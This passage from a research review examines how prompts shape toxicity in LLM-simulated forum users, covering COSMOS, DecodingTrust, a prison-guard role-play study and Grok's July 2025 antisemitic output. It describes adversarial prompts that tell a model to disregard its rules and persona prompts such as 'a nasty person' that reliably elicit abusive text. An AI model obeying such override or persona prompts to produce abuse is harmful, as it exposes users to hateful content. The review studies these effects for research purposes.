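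Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025) ran the closest independent test in *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*. They used six open assistant models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to simulate discussions that began with real comments from heated Reddit threads. Some of the simulated users were trolls. Given a minimal instruction to behave like humans, the other users ignored the trolls and stayed polite, but they became more toxic when instructed to respond to toxic content, even in discussions without trolls.

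This supports the conclusions in COSMOS that models can be too polite when the prompt doesn't mention toxicity, and that a short addition to the prompt can change that. It also shows that assistant models, not only uncensored ones, respond to such additions. But the effect depended on the model. Only the smaller Llama model (8 billion parameters) clearly became more toxic as its discussions went on, and the larger Qwen model seemed unable to write toxic comments.

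Tsirmpas and colleagues did not try a calibrated instruction, so their study can't show whether one would have worked better. But they found a side effect that the COSMOS test could have missed. They compared how much comments repeated one another within simulated and human discussions. For four of the six models, the instruction to respond to toxic content made the simulated discussions less like the human ones on this measure, so an instruction can make toxicity more realistic while making discussions less realistic in another way.

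### A cleaner test

A better experiment would keep everything in the prompt the same except for one element at a time. The six instructions below are invented, but they include the main ingredients of the COSMOS templates:

| Name | Instruction about language |
|---|---|
| Silent | None |
| Permission | "You may use toxic language." |
| Permission with a basis | "You may use toxic language if it fits your personality and the thread." |
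| Decision | "Decide whether to use toxic language." |
| Decision with a basis | "Decide whether to use toxic language, based on your personality and the thread." |
| Style only | "Decide how to write, based on your personality and the thread." |

Suppose that plain permission again produces far too much toxicity. If adding a basis brings it down to the human level, that supports Fidone and colleagues' explanation. If the plain decision works just as well, the separate step matters more than the reference to personality. Only the combination may work. The style-only instruction would show whether the prompt has to name toxic language, which COSMOS didn't test. If it worked, researchers could keep the behavior they want to measure out of the prompt.

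The length limit, the examples of toxic language, the topics and the position of the instruction should be identical in all six versions, because such details can matter. In Nakajima's experiment, replacing one sentence in the game's instructions and moving it elsewhere raised cooperative choices from 0 to 37 out of 40. The sentence changed in both wording and position, so the result doesn't show which was responsible. Since wording alone could affect the results, it would be wise to try two or three phrasings of each instruction and check whether the results agree.

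Researchers should also test every instruction with the same profiles and threads, preferably using opening posts by real people. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) used a similar design to study how toxicity spreads. It ran each simulated discussion twice from the same Reddit post and with the same random seed, once with a toxic participant and once with a neutral one. It excluded opening posts that were already toxic. A shared seed removes only some of the randomness, because two texts soon diverge once their prompts differ. Sharing profiles and threads probably helps more, but researchers still need many texts.

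The experiment should also use many profiles, with only a few texts from each. Nakajima ran six games with each of the sixteen profiles, or 96 per condition, but estimates that they contained about as much information as 16 to 18 independent games. For the toxicity test, 300 profiles with ten comments each would be much more informative than 30 profiles with 100 comments each, though both designs yield 3,000 comments per instruction and 18,000 in total. At about three seconds per comment, roughly the speed Fidone and colleagues report, the experiment would take about 15 hours on similar hardware.

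Asking for the comment alone, without tags, would avoid most of the formatting problem. If the simulator needs tags, the researcher should report toxicity separately for correctly and incorrectly formatted texts.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) is a useful model for reporting the results. It changed one part of a prompt at a time and reported how far each change moved the answers, as a Jensen–Shannon divergence with a margin of error. For example, adding a persona moved them by 0.13 ± 0.01, and specifying an age by 0.33 ± 0.05. These figures show how much an instruction changes the output, but not whether it makes the output more human. A test of toxicity would therefore also need to report the distance from human comments and the shares above several thresholds for each topic and personality level. Resampling whole profiles would give realistic margins of error.

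The researcher should also read the toxic comments, or at least count the different insults in them. In *So let's replace this phrase with insult*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) used modified Llama and Qwen models to rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones, and found that the models relied on a small, repetitive set of insults. Programs trained on these sentences to make toxic text polite performed up to 30% worse than programs trained on human examples. The type-token ratio in COSMOS covers all the words in all the texts, so it could easily miss this repetition, even if a simulation with the right share of toxic comments used the same three insults in most of them.

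The instruction that does best should then be tested on new profiles, new topics and at least one other model before anyone recommends it. An instruction that forbids toxic language, which COSMOS did not include, would also be worth testing. With SOLAR, it could hardly have reduced the share of toxic texts, which was already 0.03% when the prompt did not mention toxicity. The test would be more informative with a model that writes rudely by default.

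## Forbidding or demanding toxic language

All three COSMOS templates make toxic language optional. Other prompts forbid it, or require it, sometimes by having the model play an abusive character. Simulators such as Y Social use bans, and the "absolutely no" toxicity label in the Voat simulation works much like a ban.

No study appears to have compared a prompt that bans toxic language with one that doesn't mention it and measured the output of both against human comments. The evidence on bans therefore comes from other tasks. There is more evidence on prompts that demand toxic language, and it shows that many models readily comply.

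### The abusive guard

*I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation inspired by the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which students played guards and prisoners. One copy of a language model played a guard, and a second copy played a prisoner who wanted either an extra hour in the yard or help to escape. They took turns until the guard had sent ten messages and the prisoner nine.

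A line or two in each prompt set the character's personality:

| Character | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Abusive guard | "Be merciless, tough, don't hesitate to abuse/humiliate the prisoner if needed" |
| Respectful guard | "Be humane, comprehensive, law-abiding" |
| Rebellious prisoner | "Be strategic, smart, goal-oriented", and rebel if the guard seems to ignore your feelings and needs |
| Peaceful prisoner | "Be obedient, dutiful, respectful", and be strategic if the guard seems to ignore your feelings and needs |

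Other conversations gave neither character a personality. Even the abusive guard's instruction isn't a strict demand, because "if needed" leaves the model some choice.

Campedelli and colleagues ran 400 conversations with each of five open assistant models. Mistral and Mixtral often swapped roles or wrote the other character's lines, which made 90.5% and 72.75% of their conversations unusable, so the analysis excludes both models. Llama 3, Command R and Orca 2 together produced 993 usable conversations. ToxiGen-RoBERTa scored the messages, and any message scoring above 0.5 counted as toxic.

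A regression estimated how each instruction changed the share of toxic messages. Making the guard abusive raised it by 25.3 percentage points, while making him respectful lowered it by 12.4. Making the prisoner rebellious raised it by 10.2 points, and making him peaceful raised it by 2.6. The guard's personality had the largest effect, and the prisoner's goal made almost no difference. Harassment and violence scores from OpenAI's moderation service showed much the same pattern.

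These four estimates are less informative than they look. The study had five combinations of personalities, apparently one with none and four that paired an instructed guard with an instructed prisoner. If so, an abusive guard never met a prisoner without a personality, and the regression can't separate the effects of the two instructions from each other. It can still compare whole pairings with the conversations that had no personalities. Adding up the published estimates gives:

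| Guard and prisoner | Change in the share of toxic messages |
|---|---|
| Abusive, rebellious | +35.5 points |
| Abusive, peaceful | +27.9 points |
| Respectful, rebellious | −2.2 points |
| Respectful, peaceful | −9.8 points |

Switching the guard from respectful to abusive added 37.7 points, about five times as much as switching the prisoner from peaceful to rebellious (7.6 points), so the main conclusion holds. Campedelli and colleagues also suggest that a submissive prisoner may encourage abuse, because the estimate for the peaceful prisoner is positive. But the estimate can't support this if every peaceful prisoner faced a guard with an instructed personality.

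Some conversations included a warning that the exchange might become toxic or abusive. Others included a notice that researchers could stop the experiment if the characters fell below a minimum of decency. Neither text forbade toxic language, and both had little effect. Telling the model what kind of person to play clearly had more effect. The instruction for the respectful guard reduced toxicity without mentioning toxic language.

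Campedelli and colleagues were not trying to reproduce human behavior, so their study has no human conversations for comparison. It shows how much an instruction can change a model's behavior, but not which instruction makes that behavior realistic.

*The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) found a similar contrast between personas and rules in models' internal activations. The study gave models 100 general questions with and without opening instructions, then counted the layers (successive stages of the computation) whose activations changed noticeably. In 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, personas changed 50% of the layers on average, safety instructions 7%, and a nearly empty instruction 5%. Instructions that lifted all restrictions affected the layers in almost the same way as instructions that imposed them.

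A ban and a permission may still have different effects on what the model writes. The measure captures how much the activations change but not in which direction, and there is little for a safety rule to prevent when the question is harmless. A ban on insults could matter much more in a heated thread.

### Permission, encouragement and orders

*DecodingTrust* (2023), an early test of toxic instructions, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to continue snippets of text. One prompt described the model as a helpful assistant. An adversarial prompt also told it to disregard its usual rules and expressed a preference for rude language. The study generated 25 continuations of each snippet and checked whether at least one scored 0.5 or higher for toxicity on Perspective. The adversarial prompt raised the share of harmless snippets with at least one toxic continuation from 1.2% to 99% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3%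 to 100% for GPT-4.

This result is possible even if most continuations weren't toxic. If each one had an independent 17% chance of being toxic, about 99% of the snippets would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. The adversarial prompt both permitted and encouraged toxic language, so it's unclear from this result which of the two mattered.

*DecodingTrust* tried 33 adversarial prompts on toxic snippets. The three most effective all included explicit instructions to add swear words. Role-playing prompts were less effective on average than direct instructions.

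Another test in *DecodingTrust* comes closer to separating the effect of permitting toxic language from that of demanding it. The models had to agree or disagree with stereotypes about social groups. One prompt said that offensive statements were acceptable, and another encouraged bias against a particular group. The first prompt raised the rate of agreement by only 0.8 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 5.7 for GPT-4. The second raised it by another 34.6 and 53.5 points, respectively, but it also named the group, which could account for part of the increase.

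Permission had a much larger effect in COSMOS, where it raised the share of toxic texts from almost zero to 27%. The gap could exist because agreeing with a stereotype is different from swearing in a comment, or because SOLAR is an uncensored model. The GPT versions in *DecodingTrust* date from March 2023, and newer models may respond differently to both permission and demands.

Assigning a model an abusive character can also act as a demand for toxic language. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) found that personas such as "a nasty person" made models' output significantly more toxic. In *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024) read 500 real chatbot conversations with elevated toxicity scores and concluded that users had mostly requested or provoked the toxic content. In one example, a user told the model to play an arrogant 20-year-old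 who enjoyed bullying. The request had a toxicity score of 0.1, but the reply scored 0.6.

Toxicity produced in this way can be crude. Yi and colleagues had models play two scheming villains from a fantasy story. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote their meeting as a shouting match with insults and physical threats, while GLM-4.6 wrote it as a tense exchange of smiles and veiled provocations. The shouting match was the worse portrayal, but a toxicity classifier would probably rate it as more toxic.

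### Can a ban backfire?

*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) reports that language models became more likely to mention a topic when the prompt named it, even if the prompt told them to avoid it. Later experiments suggest that bans sometimes have this effect but usually don't.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer on Qwen2.5-7B, a small assistant model. One version of each prompt forbade the obvious word, for example by asking for the capital of France without the word "Paris". The more likely the word was without the ban, the more often the model used it anyway:

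| Probability of the word without the ban | Answers that broke the ban |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | 5% |
| 20–40% | 14% |
| 40–60% | 21% |
| 60–80% | 22% |
| 80% or more | 44% |

The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the cases where the model's top answer broke the ban, and in 13% of the cases where it complied. Across all these cases, the ban lowered the probability of the most likely words by about 56 percentage points on average, but barely changed the probability of the least likely words. So the ban helped substantially where the model was otherwise likely to use the word, though it often failed there too.

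In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) inserted up to 1,024 tokens of other text after an instruction not to mention a word. In most of the nine models tested, the word was more likely soon after the instruction than after a long passage, especially if the passage was about a related topic. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no such effect.

However, their main measure compares a recent ban with a distant one rather than with no ban. A model might favor the word because it has just appeared in the prompt. Several of the nine models were also base models such as GPT-2, which were not trained to follow instructions.

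Both experiments used ordinary words. Rana suggests, but did not test, that it may be safer to forbid a whole category without naming particular words, as "Do not swear" does. If swearing follows the pattern in Rana's table, a ban would make little difference to a polite model and would fail most often in threads where swearing comes naturally. Until someone tests this, it seems sensible not to list slurs or insults in a ban.

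In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) gave small Qwen and SmolLM models an instruction meant to prevent toxic text, followed by a prompt designed to provoke it. These instructions removed less toxicity than activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes. But instructions worked better than steering at making a model write about a topic such as carrots. Prompts may therefore be better at adding something than at removing it, although the two tests also differed in content, since the added topics were harmless.

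### What happened to Grok in July 2025

In July 2025, X's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic content. Its developer, xAI, blamed an update that had added outdated instructions to the prompt. xAI said the update was live for 16 hours, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

The company said it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the cause, which normally means removing parts of the prompt to see what changes. Willison (2025) quotes the three instructions the company identified. The first told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The second told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in the reply. The third told it to reply "just like a human", keep things engaging and avoid repeating information from the post.

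None of these instructions demands abuse, and a researcher might well tell a simulated user to match a thread's tone and write like a human. In a hostile thread, though, such a prompt could lead the model to copy the hostility even if the profile describes a mild person. Anyone using such prompts should test them on hostile threads as well as friendly ones.

eWeek reports that xAI corrected the instructions, reorganized Grok's prompts, restored stricter safeguards and promised to publish the new prompt structure. The company had also said it would block hate speech before Grok posted it, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). A block of this kind checks the finished text, so it can work even when the model ignores a ban in its prompt.

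The incident is much weaker evidence than an experiment, because several things changed at once. Michigan Public links Grok's behavior to a different instruction, which told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. xAI had added that instruction the previous weekend and removed it that Tuesday. Users could also provoke Grok, and the worst replies attracted the most attention, so the published examples don't show how common such replies were. An experiment would test the old and new prompts on the same posts, change one instruction at a time and count the toxic replies. xAI may have done something similar, but its statement gives no figures that outsiders could check.

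### Using a ban in a simulation

A ban makes sense when the simulated community has almost no toxic language, as on a strictly moderated gardening forum. A positive description, such as "You are considerate and follow the forum's rules", may work as well or better. The respectful guard is some evidence for this, but Campedelli and colleagues did not compare the guard's instruction with a ban.

Researchers can also use a ban to test how much a model's default toxicity can be lowered, by comparing its comments under the ban with those it writes when the instruction doesn't mention toxicity. If the two sets are equally toxic, the model's default is already about as polite as the ban can make it. In a moderation study, researchers could also compare the ban's effect with that of a moderator's warning. If the effects are similar, the model might be treating the warning as an order rather than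 reacting as the simulated person would.

A ban that works perfectly, however, would make most simulated forums unrealistic, because it leaves no toxic comments. If the model follows the ban only some of the time, its share of toxic comments might match the human share by chance, but the match would depend on how reliably the model follows the ban and could change with the model's next version.

A ban can also conflict with the profile. A model told to play an abusive person without using abusive language may refuse, drop the character or ignore the ban. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* found that personas affect how often models refuse as well as how toxic they are. Researchers should therefore count refusals separately for each profile.

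The simulated users may also stay hostile without swearing. The angry electrician, if told not to insult anyone, could write, "Another triumph from the great minds at the council." Classifiers often miss sarcasm, so if a ban turns swearing into sarcasm, measured toxicity falls even though the users are just as hostile. Labeling a sample from both conditions by hand would reveal this.

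## Giving each simulated user its own level of toxicity

A single instruction about toxic language applies equally to every simulated user, but real people differ in how often they are abusive. These differences matter even when the simulation's overall level of toxicity is right.

Suppose 100 people each write 20 comments, and 5% of the comments are toxic. On forum A, everyone writes exactly one toxic comment. On forum B, five people write only toxic comments and the other 95 write none. The two forums could have identical toxicity distributions. But a moderator who bans people after their second toxic comment would ban no one on forum A, and would ban five people on forum B, preventing 90 of the 100 toxic comments there. Fidone and colleagues tried this rule in COSMOS and lost 45% of the posts and comments, including many that weren't toxic.

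*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* examined Chirper.ai, where all the accounts are language models, and found that most toxic posts came from the many moderately toxic accounts rather than from a few extreme ones. It notes that earlier research on people found the same. A simulation with a few designated trolls and an otherwise civil population would therefore probably be a poor model of many platforms.

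Researchers have varied toxicity between simulated users by putting a label in the profile, by describing the user's personality, and by showing the model posts that a real person wrote.

### Labels in the profile

The simplest way to make one simulated user ruder than another is to say so in the profile. An early study by Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, showed how strongly a model can respond to a few words of this kind. They told GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, to speak exactly like one of 90 personas, including dictators, journalists and people described only as good, normal or bad. In one test, the model continued 2,000 snippets of text that ranged from harmless to very toxic. In another, it had to say something bad about a country, a religion, a profession or the like. Perspective scored the results:

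| Persona | Toxicity of continuations | Toxicity of statements | Share of toxic requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.11 | 13% |
| "A good person" | 0.09 | 0.06 | 17% |
| "A normal person" | 0.11 | 0.14 | 38% |
| "A bad person" | 0.42 | 0.62 | 96% |
| "A nasty person" | 0.53 | 0.63 | 92% |

The scores for statements exaggerate how toxic a typical answer was, because Deshpande and colleagues generated five answers to each request and used the most toxic one. But the model wrote only one continuation per snippet, and the continuations show the same jump in toxicity between "a normal person" and "a bad person", so the wording gave little gradual control. The study had no human comparison, so it can't show how toxic a normal person should be.

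GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but anyone who uses labels still faces the same difficulty. A researcher who wants a simulated user to be slightly ruder than average has to describe that level in words, then check how the model responds to the description.

### Three labels on a simulated Voat

Tomašević and colleagues gave each user a toxicity label in their simulation of Voat's technology forum, which ran on an uncensored Dolphin model. The label was "absolutely no" for 80% of users, "no" for 15% and "moderately" for 5%. Each profile also listed an age, an education level, two to five interests such as cybersecurity or electric vehicles, and one of four right-of-center political leanings. The researchers say they designed the profiles to be plausible, not to match the forum's population, and the toxicity percentages do not come from Voat.

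In all 30 runs, average toxicity followed the intended order. It was highest among users labeled "moderately", lower among those labeled "no", and lowest among those labeled "absolutely no".

But the labels didn't confine toxicity to the users who were supposed to produce it. The classifier, ToxiGen-RoBERTa, scored 12.6% of the simulated texts above 0.5. If users labeled "moderately" wrote about 5% of the texts, then even if all of those were toxic, at least 60% of the toxic texts would have come from users labeled "no" or "absolutely no". Perhaps the model often failed to follow the labels, or perhaps the classifier misclassified blunt political statements as toxic. Reading a sample of the toxic texts by "absolutely no" users would help to settle this.

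The comparison with the real forum, broken down by type of text, shows a larger problem:

| Mean toxicity (99% interval) | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| All texts | 0.143 (0.135–0.151) | 0.119 (0.108–0.129) |
| Opening posts | 0.116 (0.107–0.124) | 0.031 (0.027–0.035) |
| Comments | 0.161 (0.151–0.170) | 0.189 (0.173–0.205) |

The intervals for Voat and the simulation are far apart for opening posts but nearly touch for comments, so the evidence that simulated comments were too mild is weaker. On Voat, comments were about six times as toxic as opening posts, compared with 1.4 times in the simulation.

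Changing the percentages of the labels probably can't fix this, because each user has one label for both posts and comments. Labelling fewer users "moderately" would make the opening posts more realistic, but it would also make the comments, which are already too mild, even milder. It might be better to give each user separate levels for posts and comments, or to change only the prompt for opening posts. Tomašević and colleagues suspect that this prompt, the profiles and the supply of links all encouraged confrontational openings. When a simulated user shared an article, the model also wrote a commentary on it, so the user could be hostile before anyone had replied.

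### How much toxicity came from the profiles?

In a separate test, Tomašević and colleagues changed one feature of the simulation at a time and ran each version for 10 days. Replacing the profiles with neutral ones lowered mean toxicity by 46.7% and the share of texts scoring above 0.5 by 51.5%, while activity and the range of topics hardly changed. Removing only the political leanings lowered mean toxicity by 17.3%, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so the drop could be due to chance. Making the model's word choices more or less random had little effect on toxicity.

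These percentages are hard to apply to the main simulation. The 10-day baseline had a mean toxicity of 0.459, about three times the main simulation's 0.143, and nearly half of its texts scored above 0.5. It was also much smaller, with about five active users a day instead of 37. Even with neutral profiles, mean toxicity was about 0.245, twice Voat's level. The test shows that profiles can greatly affect toxicity, but neutral profiles might lower it by much more or much less than 46.7% in the full simulation.

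The test also can't show how much the toxicity labels contributed, because no version changed only the labels. A cleaner experiment would keep each user's age, education, interests and politics the same, and either remove the labels or shuffle them among the users.

Neutral profiles lowered the toxicity of comments by 26.2% and the overall mean by 46.7%. Since the mix of posts and comments stayed about the same, the toxicity of opening posts must have fallen by more than 46.7%. That fits the suspicion that the profiles made simulated users open discussions too aggressively.

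### Setting the percentages

Researchers who use labels could choose the percentages from data. If *w_k* is the share of comments written by users with label *k*, and *s_k* is the toxic share of those users' comments, then

overall toxic share = Σ *w_k* × *s_k*

A short trial run provides the values of *s_k*. Suppose 2% of comments by "absolutely no" users are toxic, 5% by "no" users and 30% by "moderately" users. If all users are equally active, the 80–15–5 split makes 3.9% of all comments toxic. To match a human share of 7%, the researcher could keep "no" at 15%, raise "moderately" to about 16% and lower "absolutely no" to about 69%.

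Many other mixtures would also give 7%, just as forums A and B both had 5%. To choose between them, the researcher needs to know how toxicity varies among real users. One month of Voat data isn't enough, because the average user wrote only about two texts in that time, too few to tell a habitually abusive person from someone who had one bad day. The researcher would need longer histories or a comparison restricted to the more active users.

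Labels are easy to use and transparent, but the researcher decides in advance who will be toxic. Tomašević and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity in their simulation is "prompted via persona-level propensity" and does not emerge from the platform. Researchers who use such labels can't then report as a finding that some users are more toxic than others.

### Personality traits

Personality traits are a less direct way to make users differ. The original profiles in Y Social, the platform that the Voat simulation runs on, had no toxicity label. Rossetti and colleagues gave each user a high or low value for each of the Big Five traits, which allows 32 personalities, and told the model to stay consistent with them. This scheme can't represent someone who is average on a trait, as the five-step scale in COSMOS can.

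Fidone and colleagues checked whether personality was related to toxicity in the same way among simulated users as among the Reddit users in PANDORA. They used the Spearman correlation, which compares the ranks of two quantities and runs from −1 to 1. A negative value means users who score higher on a trait tend to write less toxic comments.

| Trait | Correlation with toxicity, Reddit | Correlation with toxicity, COSMOS |
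|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −0.18 | −0.32 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.11 | −0.16 |
| Neuroticism | 0.04 | 0.07 |

All three simulated correlations have the same sign as the real ones, and agreeableness has the strongest correlation in both columns. But the simulated correlations are roughly one and a half to two times as strong. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in ranks that goes along with the trait. For agreeableness, this is about 3% on Reddit and 10% in COSMOS.

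The link between personality and toxicity in COSMOS also comes partly from the calibrated prompt, which tells the model to decide on toxic language based on "your personality". The prompt doesn't say which traits should lead to insults, so the model had to draw on the common idea that disagreeable people tend to be ruder. The result shows that the model can apply this idea, but not that it would do so without the instruction.

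The researcher could easily test this by running the same profiles with a prompt that doesn't mention toxic language and recalculating the correlations. Nearly all the comments would have low toxicity scores, but Spearman correlations depend only on ranks, so they could still show whether disagreeable users were slightly ruder. If the correlation with agreeableness fell from −0.32 to around zero, the instruction would be responsible for nearly all of the original correlation.

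The correlations in COSMOS may be stronger for reasons other than exaggeration by the model. Personality tests are imprecise, which weakens the correlations among real people, while a simulated user has exactly the traits in the prompt. Real people also differ in many ways that a profile of a dozen lines leaves out. The five outliers among the COSMOS profiles could also strengthen the correlations by widening the range of traits. Fidone and colleagues could have made a fairer comparison by selecting Reddit users with the same trait scores as the simulated ones.

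The correlations also come from only 30 profiles, which wrote all of the thousands of posts and comments. A few profiles could have a large influence, especially if their traits happen to coincide with other attributes. For example, user 19 is a 30-year-old Republican man who didn't finish high school, with very low agreeableness, very low conscientiousness and very high neuroticism. If he is often abusive, any of these attributes could be the reason. User 6, a 76-year-old woman, has the same very low conscientiousness and very high neuroticism but high agreeableness, and the prompt has no instructions for weighing one trait against another.

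Fidone and colleagues also measured how much each user's toxicity varied from one text to the next. The standard deviation averaged 0.17 for the real users and 0.20 for the simulated ones. It is encouraging that the simulated users weren't equally rude all the time, but this measure doesn't show whether each user's average level was right.

### Examples of a real user's posts

A researcher who wants to simulate particular people can show the model what those people have written. Nudo and colleagues did this for 1,186 X users, with a smaller and a larger model from each of Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. Toxic replies were rare when the model was given only a user's political leaning. They were more common when it was given the username, biography and 30 past posts, and in that condition the two Google models exceeded the human share of about 5%.

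That comparison treats all users as one group. To find out whether a reply was too toxic for the particular person it imitated, Nudo and colleagues calculated its percentile rank among that person's own posts:

*P*(*t*) = (number of the user's posts that score *t* or less) / *M*

Here *t* is the toxicity score of the simulated reply and *M* is the number of posts in the prompt, which was 30. If a user had only five posts, with scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.70, a simulated reply that scored 0.35 would be at least as toxic as four of the five, so its rank would be 80%. A reply that scored 0.03 would rank at 20%, and one that scored 0.75 would rank at 100%.

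A single high rank means little, since everyone is sometimes ruder than usual. But if a model imitated its users' toxicity perfectly, and its replies came from the same kind of situation as their posts, the ranks would be spread evenly from 0% to 100%. With 30 posts per user, only about 3% of replies would be more toxic than all of that user's posts.

Nearly all the models overshot the user's typical toxicity. Replies from the larger Mistral and DeepSeek models tended to rank high. The ranks for Google's models were fairly even but peaked sharply at 100%, so an unusually large number of replies were at least as toxic as anything the person had written in the prompt. The Mistral models' ranks formed roughly a bell shape, which is also unrealistic because it means that the replies kept to the person's typical tone and were seldom as mild or as abusive as the person's own extremes.

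Most models overshot their users, yet only Google's exceeded the human share of toxic replies. Both results are possible because a percentile rank doesn't measure the size of the difference. If all of someone's posts score below 0.10, a reply at 0.12 gets a rank of 100%, though few readers would find it rude. Researchers should therefore report percentile ranks together with the share of replies above a threshold.

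The ranks also lack a human baseline. The simulated texts were all replies to political posts, whereas a person's 30 past posts may have been written in calmer situations. People may also be ruder than usual when they reply to political posts. Nudo and colleagues had the real reply to every post, so they could have ranked it against the same 30 posts. If the real replies also had an average rank of 65%, for example, a model that averaged 65% would not be exaggerating.

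### Exaggeration beyond toxicity

Nudo and colleagues call the overshooting "generative exaggeration", and found it in other features as well. The table shows how many replies contained emojis and hashtags, counting only replies that a classifier labeled as favoring the Democrats:

| Writer | Profile | With emojis | With hashtags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | 13% | 4% |
| Google, larger model | Leaning only | 15% | 35% |
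| Google, larger model | 30 posts | 32% | 13% |
| Mistral, larger model | Leaning only | 26% | 34% |
| Mistral, larger model | 30 posts | 51% | 51% |
| DeepSeek, larger model | Leaning only | 39% | 83% |
| DeepSeek, larger model | 30 posts | 66% | 71% |

Giving the models past posts as examples made all three overuse emojis even more, but it reduced the overuse of hashtags by the Google and DeepSeek models. So examples can make a model exaggerate one feature more and another less. Google's larger model came closest to the human rate of hashtags in this table, although Google's models produced the most toxic replies.

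The same problem appears with politics. When the larger DeepSeek model imitated users with neutral posting histories, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% with the thin profile to 13% with the rich one. This may be partly because all the example posts were about the election. Nudo and colleagues acknowledge that more general posting histories might have given different results.

They attribute the exaggeration to how the models were trained rather than to the design of the prompts, but their evidence is limited because they tried only one prompt for each profile. The rich prompt presents the posts as demonstrations of the user's personality and tone, which could encourage a model to pick out their most striking features. It also adds a username and a biography and leaves out the number for political leaning, so the posts may not account for the whole difference. Adding "most of this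 person's posts are unremarkable" to the prompt might reduce the exaggeration, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### Choosing among labels, traits and examples

Labels are probably enough for studying a whole forum, for example to estimate how many comments a moderator would have to review. They require no personal data, and the researcher can adjust them until the overall level of toxicity is right. Traits are better suited to studying whether a moderation message works better on some personalities than on others. Examples are the obvious choice for simulating particular people, though they require posting histories and make every prompt longer.

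A researcher could also combine the methods by measuring how often a real person insults others and putting this into the profile, for example as "You insult someone in about one comment in twenty", along with a few typical posts. The number might keep the model from treating the worst post as the person's normal tone. But models don't always follow numbers in a profile. With the thin profile, only about 45% of the replies that DeepSeek wrote for Republican users supported their side, although the prompt stated each user's political leaning as a number.

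A more reliable way to control the rate is for the simulator to decide at random whether each comment should be toxic, using the user's own probability, say 5%, and then send the model an instruction that either demands or forbids toxic language. Each user would then be toxic at roughly the intended rate, if the model obeyed. However, the user would be as likely to insult someone in a thread about recipes as in one about abortion, unless the researcher also set a probability for each topic. The method also can't be used to study what provokes people, because the thread no longer influences whether a comment is meant to be toxic.

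### Detecting caricature

A simulated user is a caricature when one trait dominates everything it writes. Comparing the overall toxicity distribution with the human one won't reveal this, so researchers need to look at how toxicity varies between and within users. If σ_b is the standard deviation of the users' average scores, and σ_w is the typical standard deviation of a single user's scores, then

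share of variation between users = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

In this invented example, the real and simulated comments vary by almost the same amount overall:

| | σ_b | σ_w | Share of variation between users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 0.08 | 0.17 | 18% |
| Simulated users | 0.18 | 0.05 | 93% |

Each real user writes both civil and rude comments, while each simulated user keeps to one tone. The formula needs a good number of comments per user, because with only two or three, the users' averages differ a lot by chance, which inflates the share.

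The same comparison works for labels and traits. Suppose 5% of agreeable people's comments on the real forum are toxic, and 9% of disagreeable people's. A simulation with rates of 0% and 14% ranks the two groups correctly and, if they are the same size, matches the overall average. But it exaggerates the difference between them, and its agreeable users are never toxic. Even very disagreeable people usually write mostly harmless comments, and a good simulation should reproduce those too.

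Another useful check is to test simulated users in situations that don't call for their main trait. For example, the most toxic ones could be given friendly threads about food or travel, and their comments compared with those of real users who are often abusive elsewhere. A simulated user who insults a stranger's soup recipe, or responds to it by bringing up immigration, is probably a caricature.

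The researcher could also show human readers single comments, some real and some simulated, and ask them to guess whether each writer is low or high in agreeableness. Readers should do only slightly better than chance on the real comments, because one comment reveals little about a person. If they are right 55% of the time for real users and 90% for simulated ones, the model is making the trait far too obvious.

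## Checking toxicity once simulated users reply to each other

A prompt that matches human toxicity on separate texts may not match it in a simulation, where each comment becomes part of the prompt for its replies. Fidone and colleagues chose the calibrated template by testing it on separate texts. For the full COSMOS simulations, they report how toxicity varied with personality and from text to text, but not the share of toxic texts or a new KL divergence from PANDORA. Readers therefore can't tell whether the close match held once the simulated users replied to each other.

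### How toxicity can build up along a thread

Suppose a model writes toxic replies to a fraction *a* of harmless comments and to a larger fraction *b* of toxic ones. If *x* is the toxic share at one level of a thread, the share one level further down is

next share = *a*(1 − *x*) + *bx*

After many replies, it settles at *a* / (1 − *b* + *a*).

In an invented example, a researcher tests two prompts on human threads in which 5% of comments are toxic. Under prompt A, the model writes toxic replies to 4% of harmless comments and 64% of toxic ones. Under prompt B, 7% of its replies are toxic regardless of the comment. Both prompts produce 7% toxic replies in the test. Once simulated users reply to each other, prompt B stays at 7%, while prompt A rises to 8.2% in the next round of replies, then 8.9%, and levels off at 10%. In a test on heated threads with 20% toxic comments, prompt A would have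 produced 16% toxic replies and looked much too toxic.

Toxicity has little chance to build up this way in COSMOS, because its users write a new post half the time and otherwise reply to an existing text, with a preference for recent ones. About a quarter of all texts are therefore direct replies to an opening post, and only about one in eight is three or more replies deep. The same prompt could have quite different effects on a simulated forum with long arguments.

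### Does toxicity spread between COSMOS users?

In the unmoderated COSMOS conversations, more toxic texts tended to receive more toxic replies (Spearman correlation 0.39). Fidone and colleagues take this as proof that the users influence each other.

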